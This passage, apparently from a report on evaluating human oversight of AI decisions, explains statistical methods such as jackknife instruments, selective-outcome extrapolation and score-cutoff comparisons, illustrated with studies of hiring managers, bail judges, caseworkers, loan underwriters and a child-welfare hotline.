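Many organizations have dozens of overseers with only a few cases each, so an evaluator has to estimate each person's readiness to override the AI from a small sample. Using all of a person's cases for this estimate creates a bias.

Suppose 1,000 overseers handle ten cases each, and all are equally likely to step in, with an average override rate of 10%. Who gets a case makes no difference, so there is no instrument. But each override raises the measured rate of the person who made it. When a case is overridden, its overseer has that override plus an average of 0.9 others among the ten cases, for an average measured rate of 19%. When a case is left to the AI, the average is 9%. Overridden cases therefore seem to have gone to overseers who step in more readily, and because those cases are also harder, readiness to step in seems to cause errors. With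 the good overseers from the 10,000-case example, using these measured rates as the instrument would show roughly the same 20.3-point increase in errors as the naive comparison.

Leaving the case itself out of the overseer's override rate solves this problem. The rate across the other nine cases is 10% whether or not this case was overridden.

When overseers do differ, the standard method, two-stage least squares, still has a bias of roughly the naive comparison's bias divided by $F$. This statistic averages about 1 when the overseer's identity has no influence on overrides and rises as that influence grows. In the 10,000-case example, the difference in difficulty was 33.8 points. With an $F$ of 5, about 6.8 points of it would remain, hiding half of the good overseers' 13.5-point benefit.

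Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the *unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator*, or UJIVE, which Kolesár developed in 2013. In this report's notation, it is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\sum_i Y_i\, \hat{\ell}_{-i}}{\sum_i D_i\, \hat{\ell}_{-i}}$$

In the simplest case, $\hat{\ell}_{-i}$ is the override rate of the person who handled case $i$ minus the average rate of comparable overseers, with case $i$ left out of both. An older estimator leaves case $i$ out of the person's rate but not the average, which usually pushes the bias in the opposite direction.

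If one overseer handles every case in a shift, the evaluator should leave out the whole shift and base the margin of error on the number of shifts. If cases are randomly assigned one at a time, they count as independent even when the same person handles many of them. This is an advantage over the trials described earlier that randomized people.

### The manual's checklist

The manual's advice comes down to five steps:

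1. Find out how cases reach overseers, and use this to decide whom to compare and how to calculate the margin of error.
2. Check that comparable overseers received similar cases.
3. Estimate the effect with UJIVE, and compare the result with simpler methods.
4. Test for impossible values that would reveal a failure of average monotonicity.
5. Describe the marginal cases, to see how far the result might apply to others.

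The fifth step uses the same method. Suppose 9% of Ana's cases are both overridden and from new customers, compared with 2% of Ben's. Dividing this 7-point difference by the 10-point difference in overrides gives the share of marginal cases that come from new customers, which is 70%. If new customers make up only 30% of all cases, a manager should hesitate to apply the estimate to regular customers.

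Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tried the checklist on 32,514 startups' first patent applications. They estimated how much approval raised the chance that a startup would apply for another patent:

| Method | Effect, in points | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Naive comparison with controls | 23.4 | 0.6 |
| Two-stage least squares | 23.2 | 1.6 |
| UJIVE | 17.3 | 5.5 |

Two-stage least squares gave almost the same estimate as the naive method and looked more than three times as precise as UJIVE. The UJIVE interval, about 6.5 to 28 points, includes both the naive and two-stage estimates, so these data can't rule either out. The case for UJIVE rests on the mathematics of the bias. An organization that adopts it can expect wider margins of error than its analysts are used to.

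### Hiring managers who overrode a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) compared managers who overrode an algorithm's advice at different rates, though the managers weren't randomly assigned. The study covered 15 firms hiring for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-center work. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay.

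An online questionnaire rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they chose. With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants. Introducing the test lengthened the time that new workers stayed by about 25%.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant and passed over another with a better rating. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The manager has passed over eight greens for the yellow, which makes eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 30, the maximum, so the exception rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average in the data was 22%.

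The researchers then compared how long all of each manager's hires stayed, not only the exceptions, as in the calculation for Ana and Ben. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 points, hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Among the quarter of hires with data on output per hour, those hired by managers with more exceptions were not detectably faster.

These managers may have had more trouble hiring. If every green applicant turns down an offer, the manager has to hire a yellow one, and the data don't include job offers. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and adjusted for local unemployment and for the number and ratings of applicants. The result also held when they included only applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which covered 84% of hires.

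There were usually enough greens to fill the jobs. The average pool had 260 applicants, about 125 of them green, and the manager hired 19%, or about 50. But a pool included anyone who had applied in the past four months, so some of those greens must have found other work. This could explain the result only if some managers faced more refusals than colleagues hiring from similar pools at the same location. That could happen, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

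A comparison of individual applicants supports the same conclusion. Sometimes a manager passed over a better-rated applicant and the firm hired that person in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. These later hires may have been the best of the people passed over, which would make the managers' mistakes look larger than they were.

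The study is good evidence that managers who made many exceptions chose worse, but weaker evidence that the typical exception was a mistake. Like Dan, the managers who overrode the test most may have been the least perceptive, and the exceptions made by more selective managers may have been sound. A firm in this position should first limit exceptions by the managers who make the most. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a general limit could hurt managers who have information the test doesn't capture.

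The exclusion restriction is more plausible here than in many studies of overrides. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few ways to affect how long someone stayed other than choosing whom to hire.

### Workload, shift changes and absences

An organization whose overseers all behave alike has to look for other instruments. Workload affects which cases get human attention, because an overseer with a long queue leaves some cases to the AI that they would have handled on a quiet day. But it is a flawed instrument, because busy overseers also make worse decisions.

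Suppose a team of overseers steps in on 15% of cases in quiet hours and 5% in busy hours, and the overall error rates are 4.0% and 5.2%. These are the same figures as Ana's and Ben's, and they again give an estimate of 12 errors prevented per 100 overrides. But suppose haste raises the error rate in the cases the team still takes during busy hours from 20% to 32%. That adds 0.6 points to the overall error rate, so the drop in overrides explains only the other 0.6 points, and the true figure is 6 errors prevented per 100 overrides.

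Busy hours can also bring harder cases. During the San Francisco power cut described earlier, Waymo was slow to answer dispatchers, but the traffic signals were also out. If we compared that evening with a normal one, we would wrongly attribute delays caused by the dark signals to the lack of human help. Haste and harder cases both make overrides look more useful than they are.

An evaluator can check whether a heavy workload makes overseers rush by looking at a type of case they always take, however busy they are. If their error rate in those cases rises with queue length, workload is not a valid instrument. Randomly assigning cases to longer and shorter queues would make the cases equally hard on average, but it would not stop overseers with long queues from rushing.

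Shift changes are a better option if they happen at fixed times. If Ana hands over to Ben at 2 p.m., the cases that arrive in the half hour before should be much like those in the half hour after. But Ana is at the end of her shift and Ben is fresh, so the evaluator also needs days when Ben hands over to Ana. Cases still open at the handover belong in neither group, since both overseers may have worked on them.

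Absences are useful only if nobody covers for the missing person. If colleagues take over the work, the absence becomes another case of high workload. Suppose Ana falls ill for a month, the AI handles her usual share of cases alone, and the error rate in those cases rises from 4.0% to 6.5%. She normally overrides 15% of them, so her overrides prevent about 17 errors per 100 (2.5 percentage points divided by 15%). This is an average over all her overrides, including those in clear cases where Ben would also have stepped in. Planned leave is less suitable than illness because people tend to take holidays when work is quiet.

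## When outcomes are seen only after some decisions

If a judge detains a defendant until trial, the defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether an algorithm's advice to release that person was right. Researchers call outcomes that can occur only after one of the possible decisions *selective outcomes*, or selective labels.

A court may know what the algorithm advised for every defendant, but not how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Storing the AI's answers therefore doesn't help here, although it made the chest X-rays easy to score.

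### Scoring only released defendants

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 800 of 1,000 defendants, but not the same 800. Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again before trial.

| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct if released | On record |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both | 700 | 70 | Yes |
| Only the judge | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Only the algorithm | 100 | 50 | No |
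| Neither | 100 | 60 | No |

The judge releases 800 defendants, and 90 of them, or 11.3%, commit misconduct. An analyst scoring the algorithm has outcomes for only 700 of the people it would have released. Of those, 70, or 10%, commit misconduct, so the algorithm looks better than the judge.

The algorithm is in fact worse. If the court had followed it, 120 of the 800 people released would have committed misconduct, or 15%. The analyst's figure makes the algorithm look better than it is because the judge had already detained the 100 riskiest people on the algorithm's release list.

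Without the third row, the analyst knows only that anywhere from none to all of those 100 people would have committed misconduct. The algorithm's rate could therefore be anywhere from 8.8% to 21.3%, a range that includes the judge's 11.3%.

### Matching the release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Review of Economic Studies, 2025), by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, addresses this problem. They first set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge. Otherwise the comparison would mix a judge's skill with the judge's preference for release or detention, and a judge who detained everyone would have a perfect record because no defendant would be free to commit misconduct.

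If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm's counterpart is a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The effect of judge $j$'s discretion is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate there would have been among the people below the score cutoff $s(j)$ that gives the same release rate. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more or fewer of them, gets a zero. A positive number means that the judge's own ranking led to more misconduct.

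The judge's rate is on record. The algorithm's rate is not, because the judge detained some of the people below the cutoff.

### Extrapolating across judges

The second step uses other judges' cases to estimate the missing misconduct rate. If courts assign cases to judges at random, every judge sees similar defendants below the cutoff. If one judge released all of them, the evaluator could observe the missing rate directly. If no judge did, the evaluator can look at how misconduct changes from stricter judges to more lenient ones and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

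In the example, the algorithm would release 800 defendants. The first judge releases 87.5% of them, and 10% of those commit misconduct. Suppose two more lenient judges hear similar cases:

| Share released, of those the algorithm would release | Misconduct among them |
|---:|---:|
| 87.5% | 10% |
| 92.5% | 12% |
| 97.5% | 14% |
| **100% (extrapolated)** | **15%** |

The line reaches 15%, the true figure. The first judge's figure is 11.3%, so the judge's discretion lowers misconduct by 3.8 points at the same release rate.

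Unlike the monotonicity assumption for instruments, this method doesn't require judges to rank defendants in the same order. But it assumes that the trend across judges continues to a 100% release rate, and differences in skill can distort that trend. Suppose the most lenient judge is also the most perceptive and detains only people who would have committed misconduct. That judge's misconduct rate would be 12.8% instead of 14%. A line through the strictest and most lenient judges would then reach 13.5%, making the algorithm look 1.5 points better than it is.

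### What the bail study found

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges rejected 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release. They worked rotating shifts, so the assignment of judges was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place.

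| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Added misconduct, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate | 2.4 points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% | 14.1 |

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The published abstract of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* gives the same 90% and 10% figures and reports that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4 points, the 69% and the standard errors come from the 2023 working paper.

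Simple bounds would have been too wide to be useful. They allow for anywhere from none to all of the detained defendants committing misconduct if released, so the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be between 0% and 98%. The narrower answer therefore depends on random assignment and on the extrapolation.

Many judges heard too few cases for a reliable individual estimate, so the researchers corrected the shares for chance variation. They also split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose earlier cases predicted 1 extra point of misconduct had about 0.7 extra points in the later ones. Skill therefore seems to persist, but a court could not confidently identify its best judges from these estimates.

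### Testing the extrapolation

The 90% figure changes little under different assumptions about the trend. For low score cutoffs, at least one judge generally released everyone below the cutoff, which leaves little to extrapolate. When the researchers used the trend only up to the most lenient judge, and used bounds for everyone that judge detained, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Curved trends gave similar results.

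The comparison with random release is much less secure. Random release would produce the average misconduct rate of all defendants, so the evaluator has to estimate that average, including people whom nearly every judge would detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate it at 14.7%, below the 15.9% among the defendants the judges released.

For both figures to be right, the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%, which would mean the judges detained safer people than they released. That is possible, but the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, which becomes roughly 6 points for the smaller detained group. The detained group's true rate could easily have been 16%.

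Even the most lenient judges released only a little over 95% of all defendants. If the remaining 5% would have had a misconduct rate of 40% after release, the average rate for all defendants would be about 16%, and the judges as a group would have done about as well as a lottery. There is strong evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm, but only weak evidence that most did worse than chance.

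Based on the same estimate, the researchers say the court could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate. This rate is per released person. Out of every 100 defendants, the number who commit misconduct would rise from about 13 to 15, because more people would be free to do so. Releasing everyone would not reduce crime, but it might still be worthwhile because it would free about 1,950 more people a year.

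### Whether judges pursue one goal

The method also assumes that judges share the goal the evaluator measures them against. That is more plausible in this city than in most settings, because the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education or the severity of the charge, the share was at least 74% in each.

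These checks cannot rule out every other motive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow advice to detain. They then returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that advice to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, apparently because it changed how risky certain decisions were for judges. A judge who has followed official advice may expect less blame if a release goes wrong.

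Matching the release rate removes the effect of general caution, but not of caution about particular defendants. Suppose a judge detains everyone accused of a notorious kind of crime, whatever their risk, because a mistaken release would make the news. This judge will do worse than the algorithm even with perfect predictions, and the decisions are still poor by the law's standard.

In the bail study, judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.4 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of someone accused of committing a very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The drop came from judges the study classed as less skilled. They may have overestimated the danger, as the researchers believe, or feared being blamed for the next such crime.

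### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in cases with similar scores. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the information the algorithm used. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, while the other judges' were worse. Both groups were therefore using information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges gained from it.

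In a survey, the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among the several judge characteristics tested, so it could be due to chance.

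The better judges also set different conditions for release. They ordered supervision 12.8 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 percentage points more often, while the others relied more on cash bail. If supervision itself prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release is skill at setting conditions. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention would not replace that skill, so a court that automated the release decision might still want these judges to set the conditions.

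### Caseworkers with two goals

The assumption of a single goal is harder to defend in public services. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) applies the same method to the Swedish Public Employment Service, where an algorithm predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work and recommends a support program for those at greatest risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers can override the algorithm. Jobseekers book a time slot for an online meeting without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so caseworkers are assigned almost at random.

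In this case, we can see whether someone would find work without a program only if the caseworker leaves them to search alone. If a caseworker gives the available places to the people who need them most, those left to search alone should find work at a high rate. Rambjer therefore compared this rate under the caseworkers' choices with the rate under the algorithm's, holding fixed the share of people who get a place.

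By this measure, caseworkers' overrides lowered the employment rate by 1.3 percentage points, and only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm. But the measure rewards only one of the agency's two goals. The agency wants to help the people most at risk, and it also wants to raise employment. These goals can conflict, as in this invented case with one place and two jobseekers:

| | Chance of a job without the program | Chance with it |
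|---|---:|---:|
| Karin | 20% | 25% |
| Omar | 50% | 70% |

Karin needs help more, so the algorithm recommends her. A caseworker who sends Omar instead raises the expected number of jobs from 0.75 to 0.90. But the needs-based measure is based on the job chances of whoever is left to search alone. The override counts as a serious mistake on that measure because it leaves Karin, who has a 20% chance, instead of Omar, who has a 50% chance.

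Rambjer found some evidence that differing aims matter. Caseworkers must record a reason when they depart from a recommended program. When they left people to search for work alone because of a "high reemployment probability," employment among those people was higher than it would have been under random assignment. Rambjer argues that these caseworkers should have done worse than random if bad predictions explained the whole shortfall. The result shows that caseworkers can predict to some extent, but not that they predict as well as the algorithm. They may also have given this reason mainly in obvious cases.

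Caseworkers who were worse than the algorithm at judging need had higher employment among the people they sent to programs, which fits the idea that some of them chose people likely to benefit. But Rambjer also compared caseworkers who departed from the algorithm more and less often, as in the calculation for Ana and Ben, and found that more departures lowered employment overall. So caseworkers may have been trying to choose people by benefit rather than need, but on average they did not succeed.

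Some caseworkers may also have been pursuing fairness. The algorithm recommended programs to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers shifted places toward natives. This shift lowered employment among natives and left employment among immigrants unchanged. An agency that cares about both fairness and employment should decide how much each matters before it calls an override a mistake.

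### Randomizing whether the judge sees the score

A court that won't let an algorithm decide cases can still randomize whether judges see its advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, for every case, but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return.

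This design compares a judge who has the advice with a judge who does not. It solves part of the selective-outcome problem by a simple argument, which Ben-Michael and colleagues set out in 2025. Some arrestees would stay out of trouble if released. Each of them gets either a correct release or needless bail. Chance makes their share about the same with and without the score, so

$$\text{change in needless bail} = -\,\text{change in correct releases}$$

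The right-hand side is on record even though nobody can identify a single case of needless bail. (The published article prints this equation with the sign reversed, but its main formula is correct.) The early data from Imai and colleagues show how it works, with a new arrest as the outcome:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
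| Released, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| **Total** | **943** | **948** |

With the score, needless bail fell by 0.7 points and mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points. The judge's overall error rate fell by about 1.7 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of roughly 9 points to a rise of roughly 6. The trial found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed such studies and concluded that AI advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

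Seeing the score made the judge agree with it only 5.6 percentage points more often. Even a large effect would not show whether the judge was right to override the score, because a human makes the final decision in both groups of the trial.

### Comparing the judge with the score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the cases where the score and the judge disagreed to find out how the score would do by itself. In the group where the judge did not see the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the score advised bail. Their later behavior is on record, so an evaluator can grade both decisions. The judge also set bail for 89 people whom the score would have released, and nobody knows what they would have done without bail.

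If none of the 89 would have been arrested again, the judge made 89 more errors in these cases than following the score would have, and if all of them would have been, the judge made 89 fewer. These extremes differ by 178 errors, or 19 points. In the other group, the judge set bail when the score recommended release without it in only 70 of 948 cases. Since both groups are random samples of the same arrestees, combining them narrows the range to at most about 15 points.

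That is still wide, but it was enough to conclude that the score alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. If both kinds of error count equally, it was unclear whether the score or the judge made fewer total errors in predicting new arrests. The judge did better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. The data did not favor the score at any relative weight from 0.01 to 100.

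The score's cutoff may explain why this result seems to contradict the bail study in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than an algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score with its own cutoff, which advised bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set bail in 25%. A rule that sets bail more often will usually do so needlessly more often, even if it ranks arrestees as well as the judge does. The score might do better if Dane County raised the cutoff until the score also advised bail in 25% of cases.

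A court deciding whether to follow its current score should compare its judges' decisions with the recommendations as they stand. A court that can choose the cutoff should compare the two at the same release rate, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did. The studies also used different scores in different places, so their results may differ simply because the judges in Dane County were better.

Researchers can use the same data to test any other algorithm that can make a recommendation for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an open language model, and found that it too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, so this result illustrates the method better than it reflects current AI.

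### Asking what bail prevents

The Dane County analysis calls bail correct whenever the arrestee would have been arrested again if released without it. But bail may not prevent the new arrest. People can pay and go free, and some will commit a crime months later whatever the judge decides. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, therefore consider the outcome under each decision, which divides arrestees into four types:

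| Type | New arrest if released | New arrest with bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Yes |

Suppose 100 people would all be arrested again if released without bail, and bail would prevent 30 of those arrests. The earlier measure counts bail as the right decision for all 100. The new approach can count bail as helping in 30 cases and burdening the other 70 people, so it no longer treats a judge as mistaken for rejecting advice to set bail when bail would not prevent an arrest.

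The researchers applied this to a second trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judge there was harsher than the score, the reverse of Dane County. Without seeing the score, the judge required cash bail for more than half of all arrestees even though the score favored release. Of these people, 14.0% were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom both the judge and the score would release. The judge may have noticed real signs of risk, but bail itself could also have made a new arrest more likely, for example by causing people to lose their jobs. The difference does not show that bail prevented any crime.

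Even with randomized advice, estimating outcomes under both decisions requires the researchers to assume, as in ordinary adjustment, that their data include everything relevant the judge knew. That assumption is more credible in Utah than in most places because judges decided from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. They used a language model to account for the police officers' descriptions of each arrest. The remaining risk is that a judge noticed something in those descriptions that the model missed.

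## Using score cutoffs and system faults

Many systems use a score to decide who handles a case. For example, cases that score 80 or more might go to a person, while the AI decides the rest. A case that scores 79.9 is almost as hard as one that scores 80.1, but only the second goes to a person. Any jump in the error rate at the cutoff therefore measures the effect of sending a case there to a person.

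Statisticians call this comparison a *regression discontinuity*. With $S$ for the score and $c$ for the cutoff,

$$\lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid S = s] \;-\; \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid S = s] \;=\; E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid S = c]$$

The first term is the error rate that human decisions approach as scores fall toward the cutoff, and the second is the error rate that AI decisions approach as scores rise toward it.

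### Estimating the jump

Few cases score almost exactly 80, so the evaluator has to use cases farther away, and those differ in difficulty. Suppose the AI's error rate climbs steadily from 10% at a score of 70 to 20% just below 80, and the human error rate climbs steadily from 16% at 80 to 26% at 90. The averages are 15% for the AI and 21% for the humans, so people appear to add 6 errors per 100 cases, but this is confounding by indication again because they handle the harder cases. An evaluator who fits a line to each side and compares the two at 80 finds that people prevent 4 errors per 100 cases at that score.

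Fitting lines takes a lot of data. With 1,000 cases on each side, the margin of error in this example is about 7 points either way. Detecting the 4-point effect 80% of the time would take about 5,750 cases on each side, four times as many as each arm of a randomized trial would need. Using a narrower range of scores makes the estimate depend less on the lines being straight, but leaves fewer cases.

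The method assumes *continuity*, meaning that the error rate people would have and the rate the AI would have do not jump at the cutoff. Manipulation of the score can break this assumption. Suppose 300 cases fall just below a cutoff of 80 and 300 just above, and clerks who want to spare their colleagues work lower the scores of 100 obvious cases from just above the cutoff to just below it. Both people and the AI would err in 4% of those cases. The AI's error rate below the cutoff falls from 20% to 16% (64 errors in 400 cases), and people's error rate above it rises from 16% to 22% (44 in 200). People then appear to add 6 errors per 100 cases instead of preventing 4.

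The evaluator can catch this by counting the cases on each side of the cutoff. For example, 400 cases just below it and 200 just above would be suspicious. Facts recorded before anyone calculated the score, such as a customer's age, should also change smoothly at the cutoff. Error rates shouldn't jump at other scores, such as 75, where the decision doesn't pass between the AI and a person. Palomba and colleagues point out that data can disprove continuity but can never confirm it.

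### The hardest cases

Palomba and colleagues propose this method for evaluators who can't see the AI's answers to deferred cases, for instance because a company won't release them to an outside auditor. In their simulated data, humans and the AI differed widely at the cutoff when the system deferred too many or too few cases, but hardly at all where the whole system was most accurate. Finding no difference at the cutoff therefore doesn't show that human review is useless, because a well-placed cutoff produces the same result.

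On the four real datasets, most estimates were too imprecise to tell whether the humans or the AI did better. An exception was hate speech, where one system's human reviewers were 34.8 points more accurate than the AI at the cutoff when the AI kept 90% of cases. A few estimates for galaxy images favored the AI. Palomba and colleagues suggest that many results were unclear because the test samples were small and because the true differences may also be small, since accuracy often changed little with the cutoff.

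Even a precise estimate is little help in judging the hardest cases, which lie far from the cutoff. In the example with a cutoff of 80, suppose people err in 31% of cases that score 95, which the AI never decides. With the same 4-point jump at 80, the AI might err in 35% of those cases if its error rate keeps rising at the same pace, or in 70% if they include a kind of case it can't handle.

The estimate therefore helps a manager decide whether to move the cutoff to 78 or 82, but not whether to stop deferring cases. If an error costs \$100 and a review \$5, as in an earlier example, 100 reviews at the cutoff cost \$500 and prevent \$400 in errors. The cutoff is slightly too low, though reviews of cases that score 95 may be well worth the money. A company that has used several cutoffs can learn more by estimating the effect at each one.

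### Car loans before and after the pandemic

Some cutoffs only change the odds that a person decides. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied 179,968 new-car loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. The cutoffs were credit scores of 720 for Nissan and 660 and 700 for Volkswagen. Crossing one raised the share of loans approved by an automated system by about 8.5 percentage points, but people still approved most loans on both sides.

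With such a *fuzzy* cutoff, the evaluator divides the jump in defaults by the jump in automation, just as the comparison of Ana and Ben divided a difference in errors by a difference in overrides. Khoei then compared the result for loans made in the two years before the pandemic with the result for loans made in the two years after it began:

| Automated loans compared with human-approved loans | Default within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months |
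|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference before the pandemic, in points | +1.3 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Change after it began, in points | +3.6 | +9.1 | +14.3 |

None of the differences before the pandemic is statistically significant. *When Models Fail*, a July 2025 draft, reported that automation did better in that period, but it used only 13,924 loans, and its estimates of 4.5 to 7.2 fewer defaults per 100 automated loans were not significant either. The larger study's 95% interval for defaults within 36 months runs from roughly 11 percentage points in automation's favor to 15 against it, so the study doesn't show that people and machines were equally good.

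After the pandemic began, automated loans did worse than those made by human underwriters. Khoei's explanation is that the underwriters made smaller, more cautious loans. They could account for layoffs in particular industries and for credit scores that relief programs had temporarily inflated. The automated systems had learned from earlier borrowers and could not adapt until new repayment data arrived. The gap narrowed in the third year, which Khoei attributes to updated models.

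The direction of the change is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of loans near the cutoffs defaulted within 36 months, so an effect of 14.3 points is very large, and its interval runs from about 2 to 26 points. After the pandemic began, crossing a cutoff raised automation by about 5.6 points. The method divides the change in defaults at the cutoff by 0.056, which multiplies any other effect of the cutoff on defaults by about 18. If borrowers just above a cutoff also got slightly riskier loan terms for another reason, and this raised defaults by 0.2 points, the method would wrongly attribute a 3.6-point increase to automation.

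Khoei checked for this and called the differences in loan terms before the pandemic small. They were not statistically significant, but the check was too imprecise to be reassuring. The estimated difference in loan size relative to the car's value was 30 percentage points, which is not small.

The marginal loans may also have changed. Khoei writes that lenders using both methods shifted slightly toward human review, but the descriptive figures for these two lenders imply that the automated share of loans near the cutoffs rose from 28% before the pandemic to about 41% afterwards. If the systems had started to approve loans they used to pass to people, part of the rise in defaults could come from those loans rather than from worse predictions.

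A broader comparison supports the general finding. After the pandemic began, the default rate within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used people. The increase in early defaults was largest among borrowers with low credit scores, whom the cutoffs mostly miss. But the two groups of lenders also differed in other ways, and nobody assigned borrowers to them at random.

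Even a sound estimate can therefore go out of date. In the randomized loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues, the machine's loans defaulted less often, but the experiment covered a calmer period than the pandemic. A lender that had dismissed its underwriters because of that result would have had none when the pandemic came. Organizations should record the date and AI version for each estimate, and repeat it when the economy, the customers or the model changes.

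### A recommendation that changed judges' decisions

A cutoff can change what people decide as well as who decides. In Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, judges decided the cases on both sides, but their decisions still changed sharply at the cutoff.

An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score from 0 to 24. Court officers told judges only whether the risk was low, moderate or high, not the score itself. Scores of 14 or above counted as high. From June 2011, a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone who scored below 14. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

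Under the law, 16% of defendants just above the cutoff avoided money bail, and those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to do so. The recommendation changed at the cutoff of 14, but the label also changed there from moderate to high, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rose from about 40% to 60%. The recommendation therefore does not explain the whole difference in money bail.

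Albright could separate these effects because judges had received the same labels before the law. At that time the jump was already 6.5 points, which leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. The 6.5-point figure is imprecise because it comes from less than three months of data. Albright also estimates that judges considered the labels in only about 80% of cases before the law required them to. Adjusting for this gives the 30% to 40% increase mentioned earlier.

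Systems that defer cases to a person often show that person a warning at the same cutoff. The jump in outcomes at the cutoff then combines the effect of having a person decide with the effect of the warning. It measures the effect of the current arrangement, but not what would happen if the company removed the warning.

Albright's subtraction can help here too. Suppose people used to decide every case and saw a warning on those that scored 80 or more. If the error rate fell by 3 points at 80 in that period, the warning alone accounted for the drop. Now the AI decides the cases below 80, and the error rate falls by 4 points at the cutoff. If the warning still has the same effect, it accounts for 3 of those points, and people without it would prevent only 1 more error per 100 cases than the AI.

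### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A system fault can provide evidence about cases far from the cutoff. Suppose the link to human reviewers fails for a day, and the AI decides 200 cases scoring 80 or more that would normally go to people. It errs in 38% of them, while people err in 27% of such cases on other days. Human review therefore prevents about 11 errors per 100 deferred cases, averaged over all scores from 80 up. This estimate is valid only if the fault is unrelated to the cases. If a surge of unusual cases caused the failure, that day's cases were probably harder than normal.

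In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave staff at its child-welfare hotline a tool that rates the risk to the children in each call from 1 to 20. Staff decide whether to investigate. When the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the screen shows a flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had been using wrong inputs, mainly because database searches had mistakenly returned zeros.

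*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) compared the scores the tool showed with those it should have shown. It did not use the flag's cutoff for a regression discontinuity. The score depends on inputs that change in steps, so calls just above and below a cutoff may differ in important ways.

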